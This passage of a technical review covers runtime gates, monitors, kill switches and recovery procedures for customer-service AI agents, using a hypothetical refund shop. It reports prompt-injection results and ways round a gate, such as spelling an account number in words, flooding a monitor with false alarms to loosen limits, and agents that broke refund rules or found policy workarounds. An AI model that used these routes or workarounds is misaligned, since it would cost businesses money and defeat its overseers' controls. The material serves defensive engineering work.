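**The monitor can check a message before delivery**, which is where the shop would enforce its ban on card numbers. If the shop sends replies to the customer word by word as the model writes them, the monitor has to hold the text back until it has checked it. Otherwise the customer would see the first 12 digits of a card number, because the pattern in the refund contract needs at least 13 digits to match.

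A check run after the session can't stop a refund, but it is a good way to test a contract before using it with customers. Xiao and colleagues ran 37 rules over recorded customer-service sessions. In 97–99% of the sessions where Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome, at least one turn contained both a message to the user and a tool call, which all three written policies forbid. A gate enforcing that rule would have interrupted nearly every successful session.

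### Tests of Agent-C and AgentSpec

AgentSpec's developers tested it on agents that run code, agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, and autonomous driving. Kamath and colleagues later compared it with Agent-C and DynaGuard on customer service, which is closer to the shop. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the written policy and judges each call. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 attacks for each setting, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They repeated each experiment three times.

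These are the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three open models they tested:

| Defence | Retail: no rule broken | Retail: task done, no rule broken | Airline: no rule broken | Airline: task done, no rule broken | Retail attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 2.0% |
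| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |

Agent-C's 100% is nearly guaranteed by its design. It refuses any call that breaks its formal rules, so checking the finished session against those rules should find no violations. The result is evidence that the software works, but little evidence that the rules captured the policy. The attack results are more independent because Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful actions for each attack by hand, but the sample is small. With 17 attacks and three repetitions of each, AgentSpec's 2.0% is one success in 51 attempts.

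The most informative result is the share of tasks completed, which doubled in retail with the gate, even though a gate might be expected to reduce it. Part of the reason is that a completed task doesn't count if the agent broke a rule while doing it. An agent that looks up an order before verifying the customer scores zero, and the gate turns the same work into a success by making the agent verify the customer first. This is an improvement, but it doesn't mean that the agent solved twice as many customers' problems.

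One weakness of the comparison with AgentSpec is that Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves. They also report that AgentSpec can't express conditions on the tools' data and failed to enforce the restrictions on flight cancellations. The difference in rule compliance may therefore come mostly from what each system can look up, and where the check happens seems to matter less. With the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, the version of Agent-C that prompts again instead of rewinding also reached 100% compliance. It completed 36.5% of the retail tasks, compared with 42.1% for the rewinding version and 29.4% for AgentSpec. The rewinding version discarded about 18 tokens per run, and the version that prompts again discarded 257.

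More capable models needed the gate too, at least in 2025. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 76.5% of attempts in the retail attacks and carried out the harmful request in 29.4%. In one attack, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The model's prompt contained the rule against this, but it attempted the refund anyway. With Agent-C, none of the attacks succeeded, and the share of ordinary retail tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

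Agent-C's formal guarantee covers only sessions that end in a state the rules allow. If the model tries to stop before taking a required action, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and the rule remains broken.

### Microsoft's checkpoints

Microsoft has put this kind of check into its products for companies. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, or ACS, which is in public preview, defines eight points at which software can ask for a verdict: before the session starts, on the input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and before the session closes. There are five verdicts. "Allow", "warn" and "deny" are self-explanatory. "Escalate" sends the action to an approver, and "transform" replaces the text or the arguments, for example with a redacted version. (A different project, the Agent Control Standard, uses the same initials and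 launched six days earlier, as Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes.)

ACS only decides whether an action may go ahead, so the host, the software that runs the agent, has to stop at each point, send a snapshot of the situation, and carry out the verdict. ACS also keeps no memory between calls. If the shop used it for the approval rule, the host would have to include the approval record in the snapshot for every refund. Microsoft shows why the snapshot needs this history with the example of an agent that uses a Slack password to post meeting summaries. The password is harmless until the agent reads a confidential document, after which a post could leak the document's contents.

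Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* takes a similar view but lets the session's history only reduce what the agent may do. A supervisor's approval would therefore have to count as a new authorisation from outside the session.

Guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, have four checkpoints: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the output. The two tool checkpoints are in preview and run only if the developer configures them. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. If a developer gives an agent its own guardrail and leaves out the tool checkpoints, the agent's tool calls are not scanned.

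The same documentation describes detectors for categories such as violence, personal data and attacks hidden in prompts. None of these would flag a $240 refund, so the shop needs explicit rules. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* presented "agent controls", a managed engine underneath the guardrails that combines fixed rules with classifiers and language-model judges.

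### What a gate needs

OpenAI advises companies that policy controls must stay effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Whether a gate meets that standard depends mostly on the system around it.

The agent must have no way to reach the payment system except through the gate. This can be hard to ensure because an agent running on someone's laptop typically inherits that person's network access, files and passwords (Ableidinger, 2026, *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*). If the shop's agent can run commands and find the payment key, it can pay refunds without calling the refund tool. The best remedy is to give the key only to the gate. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, demonstrated this on Foundry for access to the model itself, using a gateway that checks the agent's identity and then logs in with its own. Restricting the network also helps. Imam (2026), in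 *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes a Foundry setting that first records an agent's outgoing connections and can then block those not on a list.

A gate can also fail to apply a rule to a call that passes through it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a rule written for one tool name doesn't apply if somebody registers the tool under another name. The toolkit has a strict mode for this, which blocks every tool it doesn't recognise.

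Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a correct authorisation check that failed because it didn't cover every service. A demonstration agent for a bank had a well-tested check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services that developers added later never called it. On 72 synthetic prompts, the agent broke the authorisation rule at a rate of 8%. A stricter prompt lowered this to 6%. One ACS rule, applied to the results of all the services, lowered it to 0% without refusing any legitimate requests.

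The published part of that rule, however, withholds a record if a field called `risk_tier` marks the customer as sensitive, and treats a missing field as "standard". A new service that doesn't fill in the field would be unprotected again. ACS denies the action when its own software fails, and it requires the host to block an escalated action if no approver is available. Neither safeguard applies here, because the software doesn't treat a missing field as an error. They also don't help if nobody has loaded any rules, because Microsoft's toolkit then allows everything by default. Agent-C is stricter. It releases a call only when the solver confirms that the rules can still hold, so it refuses the call if the solver times out.

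The situation must not change between the check and the action. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle opens two chats. Each session's gate sees no earlier refund, so both refunds are paid. Kamath and colleagues rule this out by requiring that no other process changes the tools' data. The shop's payment system should check for an earlier refund and pay the new one in a single database operation, so that it refuses a second refund on the same order. The problem can also occur within one session if the model requests two refunds at once. ACS always gives the same verdict for the same snapshot, so a host that submits both requests with the same snapshot gets both permitted, even under a rule that allows one refund. Escalating a call to a supervisor lengthens the interval between check and action from milliseconds to hours. When the supervisor approves, the gate should check the call again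 and confirm that it is the one the supervisor saw.

Finally, the agent must not be able to edit the rules. The danger is greatest for coding agents, because the contract may be a file in their working folder. In AgentBound, by Kaul and colleagues, the owner cryptographically signs each version of the rules. Nobody can alter a version afterwards, and a signed receipt for each action records which version applied. This protects the rules as long as the signing keys are safe, which Kaul and colleagues have to assume.

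### Stopping the agent later

Operators can also stop an agent after it has started to misbehave. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast for an emergency stop, but an agent that issues a $200 refund every five seconds could issue seven more in that time, and the shop would lose $1,400. Somebody also has to notice the problem before giving the order.

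Withdrawing the agent's permissions isn't necessarily faster. Wiggers removed a running agent's right to read a storage container and had it try again every ten seconds. Six more reads succeeded before the system refused access after 60 seconds. This was a single run, but according to Microsoft's documentation, such changes can take up to ten minutes. Wiggers concludes that an immediate stop needs a control in the path of the request. The demonstration has one in the gateway to the model. Once an operator adds the agent to a list, the gateway refuses its next model call. The agent then can't choose any new actions, although a tool call it has already sent will still go through.

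A gate stops the first forbidden refund but does not stop behaviour that no rule describes. An operator can halt an agent simply because it is doing something strange, so nobody has to foresee the problem. However, only a gate acts early enough to prevent a single action that is hard to undo.

### Attacks that don't need a forbidden call

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent's gate against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. They ran the monitor on recorded sessions from 22 models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Their contracts treat a value as untrusted if it arrived in a tool's result and the user never mentioned it. The gate blocks a call with outside effects, such as a bank transfer, if its target is untrusted and isn't one of the legitimate targets for the task.

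The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the gate wrongly interfered with 0.8% of the legitimate work. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer ordinary task. A classifier that looks for injected text let slightly fewer attacks succeed (8.0%), but the agent completed only 41.9% of the ordinary tasks with it, compared with 71.8% under ContrAgent.

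Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others had it write something false or harmful in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using legitimate values. If this split applies to the 5.3%, harmful calls that got past the gate account for only about one percentage point, and the gate stopped roughly 93% of the attacks that attempted a harmful call. To catch the attacks that don't, the shop would need to check outgoing messages, and a false statement about a warranty is much harder to detect than an unknown account number.

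Another reason the result is probably optimistic is that the gate took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which state what the agent should do in each task. A real company has no reference solutions. It can compile a list of legitimate targets for some tasks, such as refunds that may go only to the original card, but not for an assistant that pays whatever invoices arrive by email.

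A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after the block. Xiao and colleagues count every blocked attack as stopped and every blocked ordinary task as failed. A live agent might have finished the task in a permitted way or followed the injected instructions by another route, so both counts may be too high.

The attackers in the recordings didn't know about this gate either. The gate treats an account number as untrusted if the same number appears in a tool's result, and it doesn't track information that the model has rewritten. An attacker could write the number out in words and let the agent convert it to digits, and the gate would find no match.

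## What happens after a violation

When a gate refuses a call, the agent still needs another way to help the waiting customer. If a monitor finds a violation only afterwards, someone may have to repair the damage. ABC's recovery procedure mainly covers a milder case, in which the agent gives a bad reply that it can improve on.

### From a rewrite to the end of the session

On each turn, AgentAssert evaluates the constraints, updates its scores, emits events for any violations and then attempts recovery for each soft constraint that failed. A recovery strategy can have a limit on attempts and a fallback strategy to try once that limit is reached. Bhardwaj orders the strategies from least to most severe: changing the prompt, reducing autonomy, handing over to a person and ending the session.

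The refund contract has only one strategy, a rewrite, and no fallback. The shop could extend it like this:

| Strategy | What happens | Attempts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The model gets its reply back with the failed rule and an instruction to fix it | 2 | Reduced autonomy |
| Reduced autonomy | The agent may only send replies that staff wrote in advance | 1 | Handover |
| Handover | A member of staff takes over the conversation | 1 | End of session |
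| End of session | The customer gets an apology and a telephone number | n/a | None |

Suppose the agent is sarcastic to an angry customer, and both rewrites are sarcastic too. The monitor then restricts the agent to the standard replies. If none fits the customer's problem, a staff member takes over, and the session ends only if nobody is available.

The attempt limits have to fit within the recovery window. If every attempt takes a turn, two failed rewrites use up a window of k = 2, and the standard reply arrives one turn too late. If the monitor checks drafts before delivery, all three attempts fit in one turn.

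AgentAssert also resets a constraint's count of attempts as soon as the constraint holds again. An agent that alternates between rude and polite replies therefore has each rude reply rewritten but never reaches reduced autonomy. The shop could prevent this by adding a second count that never resets during the session.

Bhardwaj's trial on live models used only the mildest of these responses. If a reply broke a soft constraint, the software called the model again with a prompt that named the failed constraints and explained how to meet them. It allowed one retry per turn, and the new reply replaced the old one in the scores. The trial did not test reduced autonomy, handover or ending the session.

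It is also unclear how much the retries helped. Bhardwaj ran comparison sessions without recovery on four models, and the average number of soft violations was the same to two decimal places with and without it. This may be because the replies were scored before correction, as the paper's description of AgentAssert's design states. But that contradicts its description of the trial, in which the corrected reply counts. Either way, these averages are no evidence that the model's second reply was better than its first.

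### Events that nobody handles

After a violation, AgentAssert by default only emits an event. It makes a correction only if the company has registered a handler, a function that carries out the correction. The ABC paper lists this as a limitation. In the paper's conclusion, Bhardwaj writes that recovery "is not bookkeeping" because it re-prompts the model, but this was true only in the trial, where the experimental software did the re-prompting.

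The company has to write the repair for each recoverable constraint because, Bhardwaj argues, a general framework can't supply a repair for bad tone that suits both a bank and a hospital. A repair might change the agent's context or run a tool again. Bhardwaj acknowledges that writing these repairs is a lot of work and suggests a library of ready-made strategies.

The refund contract shows how easily a company could overlook this. All five soft constraints name the `rewrite` strategy, and the file contains the instruction for it. A manager reading the contract would reasonably assume that the agent rewrites rude replies. If no programmer has connected the strategy to the model, customers get the rude replies and the log just records the events. Escalation has the same weakness, because RecoveryFailed is also an event and reaches a person only if a program forwards it.

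Before launch, the shop should feed in a deliberately rude reply and check whether the version the customer receives changes. It should then make every rewrite fail and check whether a member of staff gets an alert.

### Drafts, completed acts and refused calls

What a repair can achieve depends on how far the action got:

| Situation | Repair | Can it meet a recovery window? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is still a draft | Rewrite it | Yes, even with k = 0, because the customer never sees the bad version |
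| The act is complete | Compensate with another act, such as reversing a refund | Only if the rule concerns the current state and the reversal finishes within k steps |
| The gate refused the call | Find a permitted route to the same goal | No window applies, because the forbidden act never happened |

ABC's recovery window also allows a bad reply to go out if the next one is better. The better reply restores the compliance score but doesn't repair the effects of the first. That is fine for a sarcastic remark, but if the first reply gave the wrong return address, the agent also has to correct the address. A contract that scores only tone and length can't detect whether it did.

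### Undoing a completed act

Suppose the agent refunds $180 for a coffee grinder without approval and sends the money to the wrong customer. Reversing the payment gets the shop its money back, but the agent has still violated the approval rule, however long the recovery window k is.

A rule about the current state can become true again. The shop might have a soft invariant that no customer has received more than the shop owes them, and reversing an overpayment would restore it. However, the recovery window is measured in the agent's steps. The agent can take two steps in a few seconds, while a bank may need days to return a payment, and the customer may have spent the money by then. A window suits only reversals that the shop controls, such as cancelling a parcel that hasn't left the warehouse. Other acts can't be reversed at all. If the agent has sent a card number to a stranger, the shop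 can have the bank issue a new card to limit the harm, but the stranger has still seen the number.

A contract can require the agent to start the compensation. In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, with a tool that audits refunds, the rule might be:

G (OutHas(audit_refund, "wrong") → F OutHas(reverse_refund, "accepted"))

F means "now or at some later step". After the audit reports a wrong refund, the obligation stays open until the reversal tool returns "accepted", and the contract fails if the session ends first. The rule tests the tool's result, rather than just the call, because the bank can reject the reversal. It requires "accepted" rather than "settled" because the session will usually end before the money moves. Somebody still has to check a few days later that the money moved, so the shop needs a record that outlasts the session.

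The shop should require separate approval for a reversal, just as it does for a refund. A reversal takes money from a customer, and an attacker could cause harm by convincing the agent that a legitimate refund was a mistake.

AIR (Xiao et al., 2026) is designed for cases that a retry can't fix. Bhardwaj describes it as a language for specifying responses to an agent's safety incidents, with stages for detection, containment, recovery and eradication. Security teams use the same terms for break-ins. Suppose an instruction hidden in an email made the shop's agent send a refund to a stranger's account, and an audit detected the payment. Containment would mean suspending the refund tool so that no more money leaves. Recovery would mean recalling the payment and refunding the right customer. Eradication would mean removing the cause, for instance with a rule that refunds may go only to the card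 that paid for the order.

Bhardwaj reports that AIR succeeded more than 90% of the time across these stages, but doesn't say what counted as a success. This matters most for the recovery stage, because restoring a deleted file from a copy is much easier than getting money back from a stranger. So the figure isn't a good guide to how often the shop would recover a payment.

Bhardwaj suggests that AIR could take over when ABC's own recovery strategies run out. This arrangement alone would miss the worst cases, such as an unapproved refund, because ABC has no recovery strategies for hard constraints and AIR would never take over. The shop should start its incident procedure directly whenever an agent breaks a hard constraint.

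### Giving a blocked agent a way forward

A gate's refusal message can give the agent the reason and the next required action, but not the steps after that. An earlier action may also have made the task impossible to finish within the rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Princeton University and Snowflake that has the agent make a plan before it acts and checks the plan against a company's rules.

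The preparation happens once for each area of work. A language model translates the policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules and into sub-plans for standard procedures, and people check the rules against the policy. This took the researchers a few hours for each of their benchmarks. For each request, the model then assembles a plan from the sub-plans. A plan for the customer with the broken $150 kettle could look like this:

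| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Look up the order | Approval if the price is at most $200, otherwise Supervisor |
| Approval | Ask for approval | Payment if approved, otherwise Refusal |
| Payment | Refund the price | Confirmation |
| Confirmation | Write to the customer | End, task complete |
| Supervisor | Hand over the case | End, without a refund by the agent |
| Refusal | Explain the decision | End, without a refund |

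Before the agent calls any tool, a conventional program called Dafny tries to prove that every call in the plan meets its tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a proof fails, the model gets an error report and revises the plan, up to eight times. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within that limit, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. If no plan passes, the agent works from the best one available, with warnings about the rules that Dafny couldn't confirm.

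A monitor still checks every call, because the agent might not follow its plan. The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which gets shorter as results come in. Once the lookup returns $150, the branch to a supervisor disappears. If the agent then tries to pay without approval, the monitor blocks the call, and the list shows that the agent must ask for approval, pay and confirm, in that order. In normal mode, the agent may deviate from the plan if it breaks no rule. Strict mode permits only the calls in a fully verified plan, so the agent couldn't look up another order that the customer mentioned.

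Planning can also reveal dead ends in advance. For example, if two departments' rules require different actions immediately after a refund, no plan that includes a refund would pass Soteria's check, so the conflict would show up before any money moved.

### How well the plans worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 involving files, documents and computer commands from a benchmark called Toolathlon. They compared it with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, ABC, and NeMo Guardrails, which they set up so that a language model judged each call. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. These are the success rates for customer service:

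| Model | Airline: no guard | Airline: ABC | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guard | Retail: ABC | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 15.8% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 26.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 22.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 29.8% | 90.4% |

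Across all benchmarks, Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Soteria had no rule violations, but its design, like Agent-C's, nearly guarantees this. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

The largest gain, by Claude Opus 4.6 in retail, probably has little to do with recovery from refused calls. Without a guard, this model made the required change, such as an exchange or a return, in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. In one of these, it made 11 tool calls and found everything it needed for an exchange before transferring the customer. With a plan that named the exchange as the next step, it completed the exchange.

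More direct evidence on recovery comes from a test that added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Adding the monitor to an agent that already had a verified plan left Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate at 62% and raised its success rate from 38% to 62%. GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate rose from 54% to 60%. So the monitor's refusals didn't reduce how many tasks the agents finished. The test didn't include the monitor without the plan, so it can't show how much of this was due to the plan. AgentSpec, which had no plan and used a translation of the same rules, also completed 60% of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, but it broke rules in some of them, so its success rate was only 50%.

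Soteria's lead over AgentSpec was also smaller when the researchers repeated this experiment. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, which allowed three attempts at each plan instead of the main test's eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, the two Claude models finished fewer tasks with Soteria. Opus finished 13 of 43 tasks unguarded, five of them without a violation, and eight with Soteria, all without a violation.

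With Opus, ABC's retail result dropped from 46.5% to 29.8%, which is consistent with the idea that agents get stuck when a check blocks a call without offering another way to proceed. This is weak evidence because He et al. configured ABC themselves and their version still let 13 violations through, so refused calls may explain only part of the drop.

Giving an agent a permitted route also assumes that every permitted route is acceptable. In one unguarded session, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer's flight to business class and then cancelled the booking, because the airline's policy allows business bookings to be cancelled. He et al. call this an unintended workaround. Yet their cancellation rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent would apparently comply if it upgraded the booking, looked it up again, confirmed that no flight had been flown and then cancelled.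 An agent that knows why its first attempt failed has more reason to look for such a workaround, so the shop should review both the refusals and what its agent does after them.

### Whether limits may loosen automatically

The repairs described so far change what the agent does, but a monitor could also respond to repeated violations by changing the limits. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that software should only ever tighten them.

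They are concerned with monitors that measure how close an agent is to a limit. In their design, RiskGate, the safety margin for drift is

(τ − D) / τ

where D measures how far the agent's recent behaviour differs from its normal behaviour, and τ is the largest difference allowed. If D is 0.08 and τ is 0.085, the margin is about 6%. If the software raises τ to 0.16, the margin becomes 50%, although the agent behaves exactly as before. An attacker who can get the software to raise the limit, perhaps by causing many false alarms, therefore gains room for harmful actions while the reported margin improves. Marín and Chaudhary make a similar point about emergency overrides. Someone who steals the password for one can loosen the defences while they still appear to be switched on.

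In RiskGate, a program called the Autopilot may leave a limit unchanged, tighten it, or stop the agent. If a limit seems too strict, the Autopilot flags it for a person.

Marín and Chaudhary haven't tested this experimentally, and another part of RiskGate seems to work against it. A learning algorithm uses feedback to choose the drift limits from seven or eight settings, and it can loosen them as well as tighten them. Its scoring penalises an unnecessary block twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which favours looser limits. The tighten-only rule covers the Autopilot and the steps within a single check, but apparently not this algorithm.

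The objection doesn't apply to recovery as ABC defines it, because the corrective actions that the recovery mapping returns, such as a rewrite or a handover, don't change δ or k. It does apply to contracts that adjust p, δ and k according to the agent's compliance history, which Bhardwaj lists as future work. Bhardwaj expects these to give "tighter guarantees", but doesn't rule out looser ones. Suppose the software set δ to match what the refund agent usually achieves. A group of customers who provoked two soft violations per turn for a week might push δ from 0.2 to 0.4, and two violations would then no longer start the recovery window. Under the tighten-only rule, the software could lower δ and k or raise p, but not the reverse.

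Bhardwaj doesn't specify who restores an agent's autonomy after the ladder has reduced it. AgentAssert resets the recovery state once the constraint holds again, so a handler that follows this state would restore the agent's autonomy after one compliant reply. By Marín and Chaudhary's reasoning, a person should decide whether to restore it.

They acknowledge that under their rule, only an operator can loosen a limit that the software has tightened too far. Suppose an update makes the shop's tone classifier too strict overnight, and the monitor responds to the extra violations by cutting k from 2 to 0. With the costs assumed earlier, each lapse then costs the shop $6.00 instead of $2.38 until somebody notices. An attacker could also provoke violations until the software stopped the agent altogether.

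A less rigid rule would let a person set the loosest acceptable value for each limit. The software could tighten the limit and later return it to that value, but never loosen it further, so an attacker could not get a looser limit than a person had already accepted. An automatic return after a day without violations seems reasonable for limits on tone or reply length. But an attacker could wait for a refund limit to loosen again, so a member of staff should first find out what triggered the tightening.

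## Guarantees over long sessions and chains of agents

Even rare contract violations add up over a long session. If an agent complies with its contract at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, it complies at all T steps with probability q^T. For q = 0.99 and T = 100, that is about 0.366, so nearly two sessions in three contain a violation.

ABC has no recovery for hard constraints, so the calculation for them ends there. To have a 99% chance of getting through 100 steps without a hard violation, an agent has to comply at 99.99% of its steps, which is a lot to expect from a model without a gate.

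### How much recovery helps

For soft constraints, Bhardwaj adds a second number, r, the probability that the agent returns to compliance within the recovery window after a violation. A step then spoils the session only if the agent violates a constraint and also fails to recover, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r). The chance that this happens at one or more of T steps can't be larger than the sum of the T separate chances, so

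Pr[the agent recovers from every violation] ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With r = 0.95 and 100 steps, the bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion compares an exact probability (0.366) with a lower bound (0.95). The same kind of bound for an agent without recovery is 1 − T(1 − q), which is also linear and already zero at 100 steps. It is fairer to compare exact values. If failures to recover are independent from step to step, the exact value with recovery is

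(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T

and this decays exponentially too:

| Steps | Exact, no recovery | ABC's bound with recovery | Exact, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.779 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.500 | 0.606 |
| 2,000 | practically 0 | 0 | 0.368 |

Because recovery removes 95% of the failures, the agent can take about twenty times as many steps for the same risk, or 2,000 steps instead of 100. If the shop wants 95% of its sessions to pass, the agent can take 102 steps instead of five.

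The factor depends heavily on r, because it equals 1/(1 − r). With the recovery chances assumed earlier for the shop's agent (70% on the first turn after a lapse and 40% on the second), a window of k = 2 gives r = 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. Sessions can then be only about 5.6 times as long, and a 100-step session passes with probability 0.835.

### When steps aren't independent

The independence assumption is hard to reconcile with the need for recovery. If steps were independent, an agent that complies 99% of the time would also comply 99% of the time right after a violation. With a one-step recovery window, r would be 0.99 without any recovery mechanism, higher than the 0.95 in Bhardwaj's example. Recovery mechanisms are worth building because violations tend to persist. For example, an agent that has slipped into English will probably write its next reply in English too.

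Dependence between steps can make long sessions better or worse than q^T suggests. Suppose the shop's agent never breaks a rule with ordinary customers but breaks one at 10% of its steps with angry customers, who make up a tenth of all customers. Average compliance is still 99%, but 90% of 100-step sessions have no violations, because the violations all occur in sessions with angry customers, nearly all of which contain at least one.

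The opposite happens if the agent gets worse as the session goes on. If it has a 99% chance of complying at each of the first 50 steps and a 97% chance at each of the next 50, only 13% of sessions will have no violation. A team that had measured q in 50-step trials would have put it at 99% and expected 37%.

ABC's lower bound is more robust to these problems than the exact formula. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. The bound therefore needs only correct averages for q and r over sessions of the relevant length. The shop should plan with the bound, and measure q and r late in long sessions as well as at the start.

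### The drift score

To detect an agent that is getting worse, ABC computes a drift score at each step:

D(t) = w_c × (1 − C(t)) + w_d × JSD(P_observed, P_reference)

C(t) is the weighted share of all constraints that hold, so the first part is the compliance gap. The second part compares how often the agent has recently used each type of action with how often it did so in calibration sessions that complied with the contract. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common:

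JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The weights w_c and w_d add up to 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. Bhardwaj recommends giving the compliance gap more weight and leaves the exact values to the company.

Suppose the shop's agent has started to pay more refunds:

| Action | Share in calibration | Recent share |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 50% | 30% |
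| Write to the customer | 40% | 40% |
| Pay a refund | 10% | 30% |

The divergence is about 0.056. If the tone is also wrong, one of the contract's eight constraints fails, so the compliance gap is 0.125. With weights of 0.7 for the compliance gap and 0.3 for the divergence, the drift score is 0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.056 ≈ 0.104. The wrong tone adds about five times as much to the score as the tripling of refunds.

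Bhardwaj calls the divergence a leading indicator because an agent's actions can shift before it breaks any rule. The score goes up even if every extra refund was approved. That could be a useful warning, or it could mean that the shop has sold a batch of faulty coffee machines. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the reference can become outdated while the agent behaves well, but offers no tool for deciding when to recalibrate. Short sessions are also a problem, because if the monitor looks at the last ten actions, one refund more or less changes the share of refunds by ten percentage points.

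### The drift theorem

ABC's main theorem treats drift as a random process in continuous time:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The term α is a constant push away from the contract, γD is a pull back towards it that grows with the drift, and σ sets the size of the random fluctuations. Physicists have used this equation, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, since 1930. The push and the pull balance at D = α/γ. The gap between the mean of D and α/γ shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt), and in the long run D is normally distributed around α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ).

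From this Bhardwaj derives a design rule. To keep drift below a limit D_max with probability at least 1 − ε, the recovery rate γ has to be at least the larger root of

D_max² γ² − (2αD_max + σ² ln(1/ε)) γ + α² = 0

Suppose α = 0.05 and σ = 0.05, with time measured in turns, and the shop wants drift below 0.25 at least 99% of the time. The equation becomes 0.0625γ² − 0.0365γ + 0.0025 = 0. Its larger root, about 0.505, is the one to use, because the smaller root, 0.079, would put average drift far above the limit. With γ = 0.505, drift averages 0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.050, and the expected deviation from that average halves every 1.4 turns. The rule is conservative, since under the model drift would exceed 0.25 only about 0.12% of the time, well within the 1% allowed.

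The shop should solve the full equation rather than use the shorter approximation that comes with it, γ ≳ α/D_max + σ√(2 ln(1/ε))/(2D_max). The approximation's second term should depend on α but doesn't. With α = 0.2 and everything else unchanged, the approximation gives γ = 1.10, while the full equation gives γ = 1.29. At γ = 1.10, drift would exceed the limit about 2% of the time, twice what the shop allowed.

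The theorem proves that drift stays near a fixed level if it obeys the equation, which is unsurprising because the equation already contains a force that pulls drift back. Bhardwaj assumes that an agent's drift obeys the equation and that the contract supplies this force. Bhardwaj also calls γ a design-time knob, but nobody can set it directly. The shop can choose between rewriting replies and handing over to staff, and then has to measure how quickly each brings the agent back.

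D also has two different meanings. In the theorem, it is only the divergence between action distributions, while the score the monitor reports also includes the compliance gap. The theorem's bound on D therefore doesn't limit how many constraints fail.

The abstract states the result for contracts with γ > α. But in the model, drift has a stable level for any positive γ, and γ > α only ensures that this level is below 1. That adds almost no information, because the drift score can't exceed 1 by definition. An agent with α = 0.09 and γ = 0.10 meets the condition with an average drift of 0.9, which would be disastrous. With σ = 0.05, the model would also put this agent's drift above 1 about 19% of the time, which is impossible.

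Bhardwaj points out that the long-run results apply only to sessions long enough to get near the long-run level. In the curves fitted to the trial's 12-turn sessions, γ was 0.02 or less for two of the four models, so the distance to that level would take about 35 turns or more to halve.

There is separate evidence that drift can settle by itself. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open-weight models play customers in simulated service conversations and measured how far each model's word probabilities moved from those of GPT-4.1, which also saw the customer's original goal. Without any intervention, the divergence fluctuated around a level particular to each model and did not keep growing. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. (This measure has no upper limit of 1.)

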